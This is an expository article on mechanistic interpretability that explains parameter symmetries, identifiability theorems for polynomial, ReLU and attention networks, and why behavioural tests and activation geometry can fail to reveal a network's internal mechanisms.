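# Reverse-engineering neural networks from their weights

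## What it would mean to read a computation off the weights

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a neural network does by studying its internal workings. The field exists because "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn," as *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a large review of the field, puts it (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Developers design a training procedure, which sets millions or billions of numbers inside the network. Nobody writes the resulting program, and in most cases nobody knows what it is.

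Some researchers hope to recover the program a neural network runs from its weights, much as an engineer can recover source code from compiled software. One argument for this hope relies on identifiability, which means that a network's behaviour determines its weights, apart from harmless relabelling. The weights of an identifiable network are not arbitrary, which makes it seem reasonable to expect that someone could break them into meaningful pieces, though it is less clear whether this follows. Explaining why requires a few definitions.

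### Networks, features and circuits

A neural network is a function built in layers. In the simplest modern kind, which Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, define in the standard way, each layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix W, adds a list of numbers b (the biases), and puts every entry of the result through a nonlinearity. A common nonlinearity is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. So one layer computes

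a = ReLU(Wx + b)

and hands a to the next layer. The last layer usually leaves out the ReLU. The entries of all the W's and b's are the network's parameters, or weights. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. The entries of a are activations, which differ from input to input, and each entry belongs to one neuron. The nonlinearities matter a great deal here: without them, the whole stack of layers would collapse into one matrix multiplication and one addition.

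A feature is a property of the input that a network represents in its activations, such as the presence of a curve in a picture. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on image classifiers. It proposed that features correspond to directions in the space of a layer's activations, or weighted combinations of neurons. Some directions line up with a single neuron, which is then easy to interpret, but many don't. *Zoom In* describes a neuron in a network called InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such "polysemantic" neurons make weights hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

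The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A layer with n neurons has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes a toy model that Elhage and colleagues built in 2022. The network is trained to compress five features into two numbers, h = Wx, and then reconstruct all five with x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). The more rarely each feature occurs, the more features the trained network represents, because rare features seldom occur together and the ReLU can remove small errors.

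A circuit is a subset of a network's units and connections that supposedly produces a given behaviour. In InceptionV1, for example, a 5×5 grid of weights connects an early, crude curve detector to a later, better one with the same orientation. The strong positive weights in the grid are arranged in the shape of the curve, so the later neuron fires when many small pieces of curve line up. Olah and colleagues set the weights by hand according to this account and got units that behaved much like the originals. They wrote that "you can literally read meaningful algorithms off of the weights," but also said they did not understand the role of the detectors' many smaller weights.

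Researchers often check an account like this by ablation, which means removing or weakening part of the network and seeing whether the output changes. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out that if ablating a circuit changes a model's behaviour on some set of prompts, this shows only the effect of that ablation on those prompts. It doesn't yet follow that the circuit is the only source of the behaviour.

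### A complete specification

Bereska and Gavves set the most demanding standard for how much an explanation should cover. Their stated ambition for mechanistic interpretability is to "completely specify a neural network's computation", perhaps even in pseudocode, the informal notation programmers use to sketch algorithms. The account of the curve detectors would not meet this standard, because the small weights it leaves unexplained are part of the computation too. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which introduced a method for splitting weights into separate mechanisms, describes the field's ultimate goal in similar terms, as a map from a network's parameters to algorithms that humans can understand.

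Many researchers in the field now aim for less than complete mechanistic understanding. Barez and colleagues list complete understanding as one of six research orientations, alongside a pragmatic one that judges methods by how well they perform on safety-related tasks. So someone could think complete understanding is hopeless and still see a point in looking inside models.

It is also hard to say when the ambition would be achieved. The field has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description", as *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) instead defines understanding by its uses. By this definition, a person understands a network's decision-making if knowing its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or reach some other practical goal,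 such as controlling it more precisely. This demands less in at least one respect, because an engineer might learn to edit one behaviour reliably without having pseudocode for the rest.

Sharkey and colleagues also break reverse engineering down into three steps, which they take to be the same for an engine, a piece of software or a neural network:

1. Decomposition: break the object into simpler parts.
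2. Description: form hypotheses about what each part does and how the parts interact.
3. Validation: test whether the hypotheses are correct.

If a hypothesis fails, the researcher revises it or decomposes the network differently. For the curve detectors, researchers decomposed the network into neurons and the weights between them, described a detector as adding up small curves into a bigger one, and validated that description with tests that included drawing artificial curves and rebuilding the circuit by hand.

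The first difficulty is how to divide the network into parts. Neurons are the obvious choice, but many of them are polysemantic. Attention heads, the units that move information between words in a language model, have the same problem, and some representations seem to spread over several layers. This is one motive for methods that decompose the weights themselves. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) stresses that the weights, together with the nonlinearities, do the computing.

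### Why identifiability might help

One worry about reading a computation off the weights is that different weights can compute the same function. A network with one input, one neuron and one output computes 2·ReLU(3x) if the weight into the neuron is 3 and the weight out of it is 2. If the weight in is 1 and the weight out is 6, it computes 6·ReLU(x). Both networks output 0 when x is negative and 6x when x is positive. An analyst who said that the first network "triples the input and then doubles the result" would be describing its weights correctly, but the split into 3 and 2 is arbitrary, because any two positive weights whose product is 6 give the same function.

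The same thing happens in networks of any size. In a ReLU network, multiplying all the weights into a neuron, and its bias, by a positive number λ and dividing the weights out of it by λ leaves the function unchanged. So does reordering the neurons within a layer. Changes like these are called parameter symmetries, and language models have even more of them. According to *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025), any of a family of invertible matrices can be inserted, along with its inverse, between two of the weight matrices in an attention head without affecting the head's output, so a single entry of either weight matrix has no meaning on its own.

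In *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions and Identifiability of Deep Neural Networks*, Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) ask which parameter settings produce a given function. The set of all such settings is called the function's fiber. A setting is identifiable if the others in its fiber differ from it only by the known, harmless symmetries of relabelling and rescaling. Mathematicians have proved that identifiable settings exist for a wide range of architectures, though not that every setting is identifiable.

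Suppose a network's parameters are identifiable, so that every network of the same architecture that computes the same function is a relabelled copy of it. All these networks must then share any fact about the weights that the symmetries leave unchanged. In the one-neuron network, the symmetries can change the separate values 3 and 2 but not their product, 6. If the neuron has a bias, so that the network computes p·ReLU(qx + c) with q positive, the symmetries also preserve the input at which the neuron switches on, −c/q. Such facts are determined by the function and don't depend on how training happened to represent it. Two laboratories that separately trained networks to the same function would find the same neurons with the same connections, up to order and scale. A reverse engineer would then have a definite object to describe, and good reason to treat its parts as the parts of the computation.

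The phrase "of the same architecture" matters because uniqueness depends on both the function and the architecture. With two neurons, for example, 6·ReLU(x) can also be written as 2·ReLU(x) + 4·ReLU(x), 1·ReLU(x) + 5·ReLU(x), or infinitely many other sums.

Some mathematicians explicitly link identifiability to interpretability. In *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025) call identifiability "critical to ensure interpretability in representation learning", and also critical for provably obtaining disentangled representations and for studying causal models. They make these claims in the introduction, citing earlier work, while their own theorems are about when the weights of a certain class of networks are unique. "Critical" could mean either necessary or sufficient. If identifiability is only *necessary* for finding causally separate parts,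 a network that has it may still be hard to interpret. The hopeful argument requires it to be *sufficient*, or close to it.

### Three questions in one

Getting from "the behaviour fixes the weights" to "we can find the causal parts" means answering yes to three different questions:

1. Does the network's behaviour fix its weights?
2. Do the weights fix one mechanistic account of what the network does?
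3. Do the parts of that account match causal variables?

Whether a network's behaviour determines its weights matters most to someone who can't see inside the network and has to infer the weights from inputs and outputs. (Grillo and Montúfar use "reverse-engineering" for this task too.) An interpretability researcher normally has the weights already. A uniqueness theorem would show that no essentially different weights could have produced the same function, which is useful when comparing two networks, but it would not explain what any of the weights are for.

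The theorem does matter when researchers study an imitation in place of the original. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* warns that matching a network's behaviour does not guarantee matching its parameters, since different parameters may produce the same behaviour. "Behaviour" in the theorems also usually means the output on every possible input, which no test set covers. The functions 6·ReLU(x) and 6x agree on every positive number, so testing only positive numbers would not reveal the ReLU.

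Whether the weights fix one account is a separate matter, and a tiny example shows how they might fail to. Imagine a layer that simply copies two numbers, x₁ and x₂. Its weight matrix is the identity matrix, and there is no doubt about any entry. One account says the layer has two parts, one that carries x₁ and one that carries x₂. Another account says that one part carries the sum x₁ + x₂ and the other carries the difference x₁ − x₂, from which the output recovers both numbers. In matrices:

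[1 0; 0 1] = [1 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 0 1] = ½[1 1; 1 1] + ½[1 −1; −1 1]

Both pairs of parts add up exactly to the known weights, so an analyst needs other information to choose between them, such as which inputs actually occur or what the next layer does with the result. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines whether mechanistic explanations in general are unique.

A network is already a causal model in a trivial sense, because if you change one activation, you can calculate the effect on everything downstream with simple arithmetic. *Mechanistic?* (2024), an essay on what the field's name means, defines a causal mechanism as a function that turns some of a model's variables (the causes) into others (the effects), and every neuron fits that definition. Interpretability researchers want a much shorter causal model that is still true of the network. The link between the two is called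 causal abstraction, which is a mapping from states of the network to the variables of a simpler algorithm. The mapping has to hold under interventions. If the algorithm has a variable for "the subject is plural", then flipping it and making the corresponding change in the network should lead to the same output.

### Two senses of "causally disentangled"

People who call a model causally disentangled may mean either of two things, which are easy to confuse.

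They may mean that the *network* has separable parts. Chindemi and Grewe (2026), in *The Ups and Downs of Backprop Weights*, compare this to an electric motor, whose bearings, sensors and controllers each do one job, so a mechanic can find and replace a worn one. If every piece of metal contributed to every job, any repair would mean rebuilding the motor. For a neural network, they ask that each functional component stay linked to a particular set of parameters across contexts, and that ablating those parameters damage that component and leave unrelated ones mostly intact. For instance, a network should still be able to recognise a moving object after losing its estimate of the object's motion. They call this property "functional parameter identifiability". It differs from identifiability in the theorems, because a network could have unique weights and still fail all these ablation tests.

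Or they may mean that the network's internal variables match the separate variables in the *world* that produced the data. Causal representation learning studies this kind of match. As Joshi and colleagues describe it, the field generally assumes that hidden variables c generate the observations x through an unknown process x = g(c), and it looks for conditions under which c can be recovered from x, up to order and scale. Recovering c usually requires data in which the hidden variables have changed in different ways. If sentiment and topic always shift together in a set of texts, no method can tell from those texts alone which is which.

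A model can be disentangled in one of these senses and not in the other. A network might have two cleanly removable parts that each track a blend of sentiment and topic. Another network might have one neuron for an object's speed and another for its identity, while the weights that compute the two overlap so much that ablating either computation harms the other. More generally, Chindemi and Grewe point out that someone can read a network's internal code without knowing which parameters produce it or whether those parameters can be changed selectively.

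Reverse engineers mostly want to find separable parts of the network. The disentangled representations and causal models that Usevich and colleagues mention have more to do with hidden variables in the world. A theorem that recovers weights from a function includes no term for the process that generated the data, so inferring those variables from the weights requires a further assumption about that process.

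## Theorems on when a network's behaviour determines its weights

The realization map sends each setting of an architecture's weights to the function that the network computes with those weights. A function's fiber is the set of all weight settings that compute it. A fiber can be as small as one setting and its relabelled copies, or as large as a continuous range of essentially different settings.

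Behaviour can determine weights to different degrees, as models with one or two weights show. If a model outputs w·x, its behaviour gives w exactly. If it outputs w²·x, its behaviour gives w only up to sign, so w = 3 and w = −3 are indistinguishable. If it outputs sin(w)·x, infinitely many values of w fit, but for almost every w these values are isolated, so any small enough change to w changes the function. If it outputs u·v·x, one can gradually scale u up and v down by the same factor, without limit, and the function stays the same.

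Usevich and colleagues define the first two grades for whole architectures. An architecture is globally identifiable if almost every setting of its weights is the only one in its fiber, up to the agreed symmetries. It is finitely identifiable if almost every fiber contains finitely many essentially different settings. "Almost every" means all except a set of measure zero, which a random draw from a continuous distribution would hit with probability zero. Local identifiability, the weakest grade, requires only that no essentially different setting near the given one produces the same function.

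### The standard symmetries

Which settings count as "essentially different" depends on which symmetries everyone agrees to ignore. Most of the usual ones appear in the survey by Zhao and colleagues:

| Part of the network | Change that leaves the function alone |
|---|---|
| Any layer with the same nonlinearity on every neuron | Reorder the neurons, along with their weights in and out |
| ReLU neuron | Multiply the weights in (and the bias) by λ > 0, divide the weights out by λ |
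| Neuron that raises its input to the power r | Multiply the weights in by any α ≠ 0, divide the weights out by αʳ |
| Tanh neuron | Flip the sign of the weights in and the weights out |
| Two matrices with no nonlinearity between them | Insert any invertible matrix and its inverse |
| Query and key matrices of an attention head | Replace Q by QG and K by KG⁻ᵀ, for any invertible G |
| Value and output matrices of an attention head | Insert any invertible matrix and its inverse |
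| Attention heads in one layer | Reorder the heads |

The attention rows need some explanation. An attention head decides how much one token (a word or piece of a word) should draw on another by turning the first into a query vector and the second into a key vector, then taking their inner product. The matrices Q and K that produce these vectors therefore affect the result only through the product QKᵀ, and

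(QG)(KG⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = QGG⁻¹Kᵀ = QKᵀ.

If the queries have 64 dimensions, G has 64² = 4,096 entries, and varying them continuously has no effect on behaviour. So a theorem can at best recover the product of Q and K, not Q and K separately.

A list of symmetries like this one is complete for an architecture if the listed symmetries relate any two weight settings in the same fiber. Zhao and colleagues trace completeness results back to the early 1990s. Sussmann, and then Fefferman and Markel, showed that under certain conditions, two tanh networks that compute the same function must have the same architecture and the same weights, up to reordering and sign flips. ReLU networks are harder because they can have symmetries that are not on the list.

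### Squared activations: a worked example

The easiest networks to analyse by hand are polynomial ones, in which the nonlinearity raises each number to a fixed power. Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons that square what they receive, and one output:

y = x₁² + x₂².

The obvious weights have one neuron read x₁ and the other read x₂. But expanding the brackets shows that

x₁² + x₂² = ½(x₁ + x₂)² + ½(x₁ − x₂)²,

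so a network whose neurons read the sum and the difference computes the same thing. No reordering or rescaling turns a neuron that reads x₁ into one that reads x₁ + x₂. There are infinitely many other solutions too. The output is the squared distance from the origin, which stays the same however one rotates the axes, so neurons that read cos θ·x₁ + sin θ·x₂ and −sin θ·x₁ + cos θ·x₂ work for every angle θ. This architecture isn't even locally identifiable.

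If the same two neurons must also produce a second output, x₁² − x₂², the sum-and-difference neurons no longer work. With u = x₁ + x₂ and v = x₁ − x₂, the second output equals u·v, which no weighted sum of u² and v² can produce.

Nothing else works either, which follows from the sum of the two outputs, 2x₁², and their difference, 2x₂². If the neurons compute (a·x)² and (b·x)², the weight vectors a and b must point along different lines, since otherwise both outputs would be multiples of the same square. Some weighted sum of the two squares has to equal 2x₁², which is zero along exactly one line, x₁ = 0. If both squares had nonzero weight, their sum would be zero only at the origin when the weights have the same sign, and along two lines when the signs differ. So only one neuron contributes to 2x₁², and its input is a multiple of x₁. By the same argument, the other neuron's input is a multiple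 of x₂. The weights are now unique up to order and scale.

Every pair of perpendicular directions fits the first output equally well. The second output helps distinguish between them because it depends on x₁ and x₂ in different ways.

### Widths and degrees

Usevich and colleagues generalise this. For a network without biases that has d₀ inputs, d₁ hidden neurons, d₂ outputs and activations of degree r, they prove global identifiability whenever

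r ≥ (2d₁ − min(d₁, d₂)) / (min(d₀, d₁) − 1),

provided there are at least two inputs, two hidden neurons and degree two. With two inputs and two hidden neurons, the right-hand side is 3 for a single output and 2 for two outputs. That matches the worked example: squares suffice with two outputs, while one output needs cubes. (The function x₁³ + x₂³ does determine its weights.)

The proof arranges the polynomial's coefficients in a tensor, which is a table of numbers with any number of axes. Each hidden neuron contributes one simple piece, so finding the weights means splitting the tensor into such pieces. A matrix, which has two axes, can be split in many ways, as the identity matrix was in the layer that copies two numbers. A tensor with three or more axes can often be split in only one way, and a classical result of Kruskal's gives conditions for this. The second output in the example supplies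 the third axis. For networks with one hidden layer that meet the condition, standard algorithms can compute the weights from the polynomial in reasonable time.

For deeper networks, Usevich and colleagues prove what they call a localization theorem. Take each pair of consecutive layers and treat it as a small network of its own, but set its number of inputs to the narrowest width that the data has passed through so far. If every one of these small networks is finitely identifiable, so is the whole. Several rules follow for networks without biases:

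- If the layers never get wider from input to output and every layer before the output has at least two neurons, squares are enough, except that a network with a single output needs degree three in its last hidden layer.
- If every layer before the output has at least two neurons, degree 2d − 1 is always enough for a hidden layer of d neurons.
- In a network that narrows to b neurons and then widens again, a later hidden layer of d neurons can have degree r as long as d/r is at most b − 1.

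Similar conditions apply to networks with biases. All of these conditions are sufficient, and Usevich and colleagues note that stronger tensor theorems would improve some of them. The weights cannot be unique if a layer has too many neurons for its inputs. For example, three inputs have only six products of degree two (x₁², x₂², x₃², x₁x₂, x₁x₃ and x₂x₃), so if seven neurons square combinations of those inputs, at least one is redundant.

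If a polynomial network can represent a function, adding one neuron to any hidden layer gives infinitely many essentially different ways to represent the same function. A network with even one more neuron than its function needs is therefore not identifiable. This makes the theorems hard to apply to practical models, which are usually much larger than they need to be.

The deep results also establish only finite identifiability. Usevich and colleagues conjecture that global identifiability holds under the same assumptions, but they give an example to show that it could not hold for every individual setting. The two outputs (x₁² + x₂²)² and (x₁² − x₂²)² have an obvious network: square the inputs, take the sum and difference, and square again. But one can instead square x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ first, combine the results into x₁² + x₂² and 2x₁x₂, and square those. The first square is the first output,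 and subtracting the second square from it gives the second output, because

(x₁² + x₂²)² − (2x₁x₂)² = (x₁² − x₂²)².

The two networks pass different quantities between layers, and in each of them every pair of consecutive layers has unique weights when considered alone. Such examples have measure zero, but a network that had learned a tidy algorithm might well have weights with exact coincidences like the ones in this example, where every weight is 0, ½, −½, 1 or −1.

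### Recovering a ReLU network from its bends

A ReLU network computes a piecewise linear function that bends wherever a neuron switches on or off. Rolnick and Kording showed in 2020 that the weights can be recovered from these bends.

A first-layer neuron switches on where w·x + b = 0, which is a straight line for two inputs and a hyperplane for more. The direction of the line gives w and its position gives b, both up to scale. A second-layer neuron also has a boundary, but the neuron depends on x through the first layer, so its boundary changes direction wherever it crosses the line of a first-layer neuron that feeds into it.

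For example, let the first layer compute h₁ = ReLU(x₁) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂), and let one second-layer neuron compute ReLU(h₁ + 2h₂ − 1). Where x₁ and x₂ are both positive, this neuron's boundary is the slanted line x₁ + 2x₂ = 1. When the boundary crosses into negative x₂, h₂ is zero, so the boundary becomes the vertical line x₁ = 1. When it crosses into negative x₁, it becomes the horizontal line x₂ = ½. Assume that other neurons in the second layer keep both axes visible as bends in the final output. Someone who could see only the bends would then find two straight lines and a broken line that turns exactly where it meets them. They could reason as follows:

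1. Where two boundaries cross, the one that goes straight on belongs to the earlier layer and the one that turns belongs to the later layer.
2. The straight lines give the first layer's weights, up to scale.
3. The slope of the slanted piece shows that the second-layer neuron weights h₂ twice as heavily as h₁, and its position gives the bias.
4. Below the horizontal axis the broken line ignores x₂ altogether, so that must be the side on which h₂ is off.

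Once the first layer is known, one can treat its outputs as the new inputs and repeat the procedure for deeper layers. The weights out of the last hidden layer follow from how sharply the network's output bends.

Grillo and Montúfar restate this result with its restrictions made explicit. The boundaries of any two neurons in adjacent layers have to cross somewhere, and every bend in the relevant part of input space has to show up in the final output. Even then, the argument proves only that no *other* network meeting these conditions computes the same function. It also leaves one ambiguity in the last hidden layer, because there is no later boundary to show which side of a bend is the "on" side. This ambiguity can be real. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, the functions

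ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(−x₁) + ReLU(−x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

differ by x₁ + x₂ − (x₁ + x₂) = 0. All the neurons have switched sides, and the function is the same. Grillo and Montúfar show that this requires an exact cancellation, which almost all settings avoid.

They then prove, much more generally, that every ReLU architecture whose input and hidden layers all have width at least two has a nonempty open set of identifiable settings. No other setting of the same architecture gives the same function as a member of this set, except that member's reordered and rescaled copies. Earlier theorems covered only architectures whose layers never widen, or whose hidden layers are all at least as wide as the input.

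The proof builds a suitable network layer by layer. Within a chosen region of input space, the boundaries of each layer run nearly parallel without touching, and the boundaries of the next layer cut across all of them. Small changes to the weights preserve these crossings, so every setting in a neighbourhood can be reconstructed from the bends in its function. Finally, Grillo and Montúfar discard any functions that a degenerate setting could also produce.

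For degenerate settings, the bends may not even reveal which layer did what. One of their examples is the function

f(x) = min(0, max(x₂ − x₁ + 1, −x₂)),

which bends along three rays that meet at the point (1, 0). For each of the three rays, they give a network in which that ray comes from the first layer and the other two come from the second. An explanation that begins "first the network checks whether x₂ is positive" would be true of one of these networks and false of the others.

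### An open set is not almost all

An open set of weight settings includes all settings close enough to any setting in it. It therefore has some volume, though possibly very little, and the settings outside it can have volume too. This hardly matters for polynomial networks, because the exceptions come from polynomial equations, whose solutions either fill the whole space or have measure zero, so identifiability holds almost everywhere or almost nowhere. A ReLU network, however, computes different formulas depending on which neurons are on, so identifiability may hold in one part of weight space and fail in another.

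A network with two adjustable numbers, s and u, illustrates this:

f(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x + s) − u).

If u is negative, the outer ReLU never switches off, and f(x) = ReLU(x + s) + |u|. The position of the bend gives s, and the lowest output gives u. If u is positive, f(x) = ReLU(x + s − u), which determines only the difference s − u. The inner neuron switches on while the outer neuron is still off, so its switching point doesn't affect the output. The settings (s, u) are therefore identifiable on the open half-plane u < 0 but not on the open half-plane u > 0.

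Grillo and Montúfar show that a network can fail to be identifiable even when it has no useless neurons to remove. They construct an open set of such networks for architectures with at least two hidden layers, at least two outputs, at least four neurons in the last hidden layer, and width two or more elsewhere.

The trick uses neurons that are always on. Outputs of a ReLU layer are never negative, so if y₁ and y₂ come from one, the neurons

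h₁ = ReLU(3y₁ + y₂) and h₂ = ReLU(y₁ + 3y₂)

never switch off, and the ReLU does nothing. One could replace h₁ with ReLU(2y₁ + 2y₂), which equals (h₁ + h₂)/2, and adjust the next layer's weights to recover the original h₁. More generally, any small invertible mixing of the two neurons can be undone afterwards. Both neurons are necessary, because the next layer needs two separate quantities from them, but the function does not settle *which* two.

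How much of weight space is identifiable? Grillo and Montúfar list this as an open question in general. Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, answer it for networks with two hidden layers, the first of which has at least two neurons and is no wider than the input. Leaving aside a set of measure zero, such a network fails to be identifiable exactly when at least one of these holds:

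- Some neuron in the second hidden layer has only negative incoming weights and a negative bias, so it never switches on.
- Some neuron in that layer has only positive incoming weights and a positive bias, so it never switches off.
- There is a first-layer neuron that every second-layer neuron weights positively, while all the other weights into the second layer, and its biases, are negative. The first-layer neuron's switching point is then hidden, as in the example with s and u.

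Only the signs matter, so one can estimate how often this happens. Write n₁ and n₂ for the widths of the two hidden layers. Within any ball of settings centred on zero, the identifiable share lies between

1 − n₂·2^(−n₁) − n₁·2^(−n₁n₂) and (1 − 2^(−(n₁+1)))^n₂.

The figure is between 99.0% and 99.5% with ten neurons in each hidden layer, but less than 0.2% with three neurons in the first hidden layer and 100 in the second. The same kind of theorem, "there is an open set of identifiable settings", applies to both architectures.

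Checking each pair of adjacent layers also isn't enough to show that a ReLU network is identifiable. Gegenfurtner and colleagues construct networks with three ReLU layers in which the first two layers together are identifiable, and so are the last two, but all three together are not.

These percentages apply to weights drawn at random from a ball, not to trained networks. Training changes the weights in ways that depend on the data, and could make neurons that never switch off more common or less common. The same caution applies to "almost all" theorems, because training may lead to exactly the settings that a random draw would miss. According to Zhao and colleagues, experiments by Grigsby and others found that the chance of having no hidden symmetries rises with a network's width and falls with its depth.

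### Attention

Language models are built from transformers, which alternate attention layers with feedforward layers of the kind discussed so far. Konda (2026), in *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention*, proves an identifiability theorem for networks made only of attention. Each layer replaces every token vector with a weighted average of all the token vectors:

yₐ = Σ_b exp(xₐᵀMx_b)·x_b / Σ_b exp(xₐᵀMx_b).

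Here M is the layer's score matrix, which combines its queries and keys. An attention layer normally also multiplies the tokens by a value matrix. Konda combines these multiplications into a single matrix L at the end of the network and rewrites every score matrix in the coordinates of the original input. He calls L and the rewritten score matrices the effective parameters.

The theorem is that the network's function determines all the effective parameters exactly, as long as L is not zero and every score matrix has a nonzero symmetric part, (M + Mᵀ)/2. With softmax, the exponential weighting above, the theorem holds without the second condition on the last layer. The exceptions have measure zero, so the theorem covers almost all parameters, and it proves a large part of a conjecture by Henry, Marchetti and Kohn. Although the function doesn't determine Q, K and the value matrices separately,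 it determines how strongly each token attends to every other token, in every layer and on every input.

The proof recovers the layers one by one. If all the tokens are the same vector m, averaging changes nothing, so the output is Lm. Trying every m gives L. Next, consider two tokens that differ slightly, m + εz and m − εz. After one softmax layer they become

m + εz·tanh(ε·mᵀMz ± ε²·zᵀMz),

with a plus sign for the first token and a minus sign for the second. For small ε, tanh(t) is close to t. The average of the two tokens therefore moves by about ε²(mᵀMz)z, while half the gap between them shrinks from εz to about ε³(zᵀMz)z.

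So the first layer affects the average at order ε², and it passes on tokens whose gap is only of order ε³. The second layer does the same to this smaller gap, so it first affects the average at order (ε³)² = ε⁶ and leaves a gap of order ε⁹. The third layer first affects the average at order ε¹⁸, and the fourth at ε⁵⁴. Once the first layer is known, one can calculate its entire effect on the average and subtract it. The lowest-order term that remains comes from the second layer and gives its score matrix, and so on down the network.

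This also shows how little the deeper layers affect the function near zero input. For softmax, Konda proves that the last layer's scores don't affect the function's derivatives at zero input below order 3 for a one-layer network, 7 for two layers, 19 for three and 55 for four. (Each number is one more than the corresponding power of ε, because the shift in the average also contains a factor of m.) Derivatives up to and including those orders determine the effective parameters, at least among nearby settings.

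When the condition on the score matrices fails, a layer's score matrix can have no effect on the network's output. Suppose there are two tokens and some layer's M is antisymmetric, meaning Mᵀ = −M. Then zᵀMz is zero for every z, and the formula above gives the same vector for both tokens. All later layers receive identical tokens and return them unchanged, whatever their scores. Konda gives the example of a three-layer network whose second layer makes the tokens identical in this way. No test of the network's inputs and outputs can reveal the third layer's score matrix, or even whether it is zero. With three or more tokens, a nonzero antisymmetric matrix can leave some tokens different, but a score matrix of zero always makes them identical, because each token becomes the plain average of all of them.

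The networks in this theorem are much simpler than a working language model. They have one attention head per layer and no masking, so tokens can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. They have no feedforward layers and no skip connections (which add a layer's input to its output). Skip connections can counteract collapse, and Konda leaves them, along with masks and multiple heads, to future work. Combining his result with the theorems about ReLU networks doesn't give a theorem about transformers either, because even two identifiable pairs of ReLU layers can combine into something unidentifiable.

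### What tests of behaviour can support

Konda draws a more general conclusion, which matters when someone uses behavioural tests to argue that a model is safe because of how it works inside. Testing behaviour can tell you at most what function a network computes. A claim about the network's parameters follows from the function only if it is true of every setting in the fiber. In symbols, if η and η̃ are two settings and P is the property in question, then

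f_η = f_η̃ must imply P(η) = P(η̃).

Of the examples above, "the inner neuron switches on at x = 0" fails this test for ReLU(ReLU(x) − 1), because ReLU(ReLU(x − ½) − ½) is the same function and its inner neuron switches on at x = ½. "The output starts to rise at x = 1" passes. "The third layer does nothing" fails for Konda's collapsed network, and more test inputs would not help, since every candidate for the third layer gives exactly the same outputs. Supporting a claim whose truth varies across the fiber requires reading the network's weights or recording its activations.

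Even when a claim passes this test, meaning that the network's function determines whether it is true, an auditor may still be unable to check it, because they can test only finitely many inputs and measure outputs with limited precision. Zhao and colleagues describe data-dependent symmetries, which are changes to the weights that preserve the output on a particular batch of inputs but alter it elsewhere. An auditor who tested only that batch could not tell two networks related in this way apart.

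Limited precision can be just as serious a problem. Konda analysed a softmax network whose query and key matrices are all multiplied by a small number t. The output's sensitivity to changes in the first layer's queries and keys falls in proportion to t, and its sensitivity to those in the second, third and fourth layers falls as t⁵, t¹⁷ and t⁵³. Halving t therefore makes the output about nine quadrillion times less sensitive to changes in the fourth layer's queries and keys.

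In one numerical experiment, Konda took a three-layer network with 96 weights and calculated how its outputs on 48 inputs responded to small changes in the weights. In theory, 44 independent directions of change have no effect because they are exact symmetries, and the other 52 change the outputs. Ordinary double-precision arithmetic, with a standard cutoff for treating small numbers as zero, found only 40 of the 52 when t was small. The missing twelve all belonged to the third layer. Konda could resolve them with 120 digits of precision, but someone using normal software would have concluded that they were redundant too.

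Konda also tried to recover one unknown number in the last layer of a network, given all the other weights and one noisy measurement of the average output. With noise of about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, the typical error was 0.5%. With noise a thousand times larger, still less than one part in a million, the error was 131%, even though the function determines the number uniquely. He chose these networks to be close to collapse, and he notes that nobody has measured how common such weak sensitivity is in trained networks.

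## Whether known weights reveal causally separate variables

Researchers who know a network's weights still have to decide which quantities inside it to treat as its variables. The way a network represents its inputs can be a very poor guide to what it computes, though many researchers rely on it when they look for these variables in the activations.

### Same function, different representations

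Take a network without nonlinearities, y = W₂W₁x, that copies two numbers. Both matrices could be the identity. Or the first layer could multiply x₁ by 10 and x₂ by 0.1, and the second layer could undo this. The outputs are the same, but the hidden activations for the inputs a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (1, 1) are not:

| Network | a | b | c | Inner product of c with a | Inner product of c with b |
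|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Rescaled | (10, 0) | (0, 0.1) | (10, 0.1) | 100 | 0.01 |

Someone who saw only the activations would conclude that the rescaled network treats c and a as nearly the same. Neuroscientists and machine learning researchers often compare brains and networks by computing the inner product of the activations for every pair of inputs. They call the resulting table a representational similarity matrix.

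Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every optimal weight setting for two-layer linear networks and found that the similarity matrix of the hidden activations can vary almost without limit. For a network that learns where items belong in a hierarchy, they found optimal weights that arrange the hidden activations in the shape of an elephant. They also changed the weights of a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons that classifies handwritten digits until its activations for 1,024 training images looked like a picture of two elephants. The predicted class of every training image stayed the same. Keeping the predicted classes is a looser requirement than preserving the whole function, but changes that preserved the function exactly also produced a similarity matrix that didn't reflect the task.

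Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) explain in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* how this happens in nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. The parameter symmetries they study affect the activations only by adding, duplicating or rescaling features. The simplest case is a new neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero. It has no effect on the output, but its activations still contribute to the similarity matrix. In a ReLU network, its incoming weights can be scaled up until it dominates the matrix.

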